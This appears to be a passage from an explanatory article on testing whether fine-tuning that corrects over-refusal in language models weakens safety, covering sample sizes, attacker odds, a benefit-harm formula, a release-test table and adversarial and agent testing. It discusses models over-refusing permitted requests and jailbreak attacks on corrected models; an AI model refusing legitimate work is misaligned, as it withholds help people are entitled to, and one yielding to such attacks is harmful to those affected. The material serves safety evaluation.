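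Testing the original and corrected models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the corrected model fails on every prompt the original failed on, plus another 1% of prompts, about 800 prompts are enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. Repeating prompts helps less because the replies aren't independent. A model that answers a harmful prompt once is likely to answer it again, so five replies to each of 460 prompts are less informative than one reply to each of 2,300 prompts.

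Small failure rates also matter more when someone is trying to make the model fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 2%, the chance is 87%. Real attempts are not independent, and many requests may never succeed, however often someone tries. But an attacker can also learn from each failure, so the true chance could be higher.

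### When more help is the purpose

A rise in answers isn't always a failure. In an OR-Bench example, a shop owner asks about popular shoplifting methods. If the policy calls for an answer and the model used to refuse, the correction is meant to make it answer. However, some thieves will also ask this question and get an answer.

The argument for answering is that most people who ask have good reasons, and a thief gains little because shoplifting methods are widely known. Refusing makes the model less useful to everyone to slow down a few people who can look elsewhere. The argument against answering is that the shop owner can look elsewhere too, while the victims of any misuse never agreed to the risk. The model may also answer the same kind of question for millions of people, some of whom will combine several harmless-looking answers into a plan.

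A rough calculation helps to weigh these arguments. Let m be the share of people asking who intend harm, b the average benefit of answering an honest person, and h the average harm that the answer adds beyond what a malicious person could have done anyway. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − m)b > mh

If one asker in 1,000 is malicious, answering is worthwhile as long as the added harm from answering that person is less than 999 times the benefit to each of the others. Advice about shoplifting easily meets that standard. Advice about making a virus spread more easily might do more harm than good even if only one asker in a million was malicious. A 10-point rise in the percentage of questions answered could therefore be good for shoplifting questions and disastrous for virus questions, and an average over both would hide the difference.

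A developer can deal with this by having people who know the policy label the dual-use prompts before training the correction, marking whether each should get a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. The correction is meant to increase full answers to the prompts that should get them, but any increase in answers to prompts that should be refused is a new risk. For prompts that should get a partial answer, someone has to check whether the response includes details the policy withholds, much as safe-completion training scores what a response contains.

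Labeling the prompts first also makes it harder to excuse a bad result. After a correction, a developer may be tempted to decide that the newly answered requests were acceptable all along. That may be true, but it would be a change of policy, which the developer should decide on separately from evaluating the correction.

### A release test

The evidence so far suggests that a corrected model should pass a test before release. The test compares how often harmful requests are refused by the original model, the corrected model, and a control fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary examples. Almost any fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so if the control also refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, the problem may be the training method rather than the contrast examples.

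| Part of the test | What to include | What would count against release |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain | New harmless prompts and closely matched harmful ones | Over-refusal persists, or warranted refusals become less common |
| Other domains | Harmful and harmless prompts from every area of the policy | Refusals change in an area that the correction should not affect |
| Adversarial prompts | Disguised requests, long conversations and new attacks designed for the corrected model | The same effort gets more harmful help than before |
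| Agent tasks | Permitted and forbidden jobs that require tools | The model does more forbidden work, or still fails to do permitted work |

Some domains need more test prompts than others. About 30 harmful prompts per model are enough to detect a collapse like Mistral's fall from 94% to 64%, so a developer can test dozens of domains for large changes with few prompts in each. With 20 domains and a 5% false alarm rate, about one domain will seem to have changed by chance, so the developer should retest any apparent change with new prompts. The 2,300 prompts are necessary only where a rise of one percentage point would matter, such as in requests about weapons.

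Adversarial testing should include attacks developed against the corrected model. An old collection of jailbreaks may consist of attacks that worked on the original model, and the correction may have fixed those weaknesses while introducing others. Testers should spend equal time attacking the original model. Otherwise, a rise in successful attacks could be due to their trying harder on the corrected one.

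Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training on chats doesn't always carry over to work with tools, so agents need their own tests. An agent may also cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, without ever writing a suspicious reply. Testers should check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Agent tasks take a lot of work to build, and even if an agent completed 300 of them without a failure, a true failure rate of 1% would still be plausible.

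Testers should record refusal and harm separately. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does this because a response that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily complied. In one of Mushtaq and colleagues' early attempts to remove safety refusals, Qwen responded to a question about walking off the side of an apartment block with a short computer function that always returned "False." A search for stock refusal phrases would find none in that response, but the response contains no harmful help. Harm labels can mislead too, since the classifier in the base-model study also counts responses as harmful when they only begin to comply or repeat the request. People should read every response that a classifier marks as harmful and a random sample of the rest.

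The developer should also test the model without the classifiers that block harmful requests before testing the whole system. Otherwise, the classifiers could hide a large drop in the model's own refusals until someone gets past them or the developer loosens them.

The rule for passing should require evidence that the model is still safe. If a correction passes whenever the test finds no significant rise in the failure rate, a developer can pass by running a very small test. A better rule is to choose the largest acceptable rise in advance and release the model only if the data rules out anything larger. Suppose the limit is one percentage point, and the original model fails on 23 of 2,300 harmful prompts while the corrected model fails on 25. With 95% confidence, the rise is less than about 0.6 points, so the correction passes. If both models instead fail on 3 of 300 prompts, the correction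 doesn't pass, because the test is too small to rule out a rise of about 1.3 points.

If the corrected model fails in some domain, the developer can add refusals from that domain to the retain set and train again. They should then repeat the full test with new harmful and harmless prompts, since the added refusals may have brought back the over-refusal. With the old prompts, the developer could keep adjusting the model until it passed without making it any safer.
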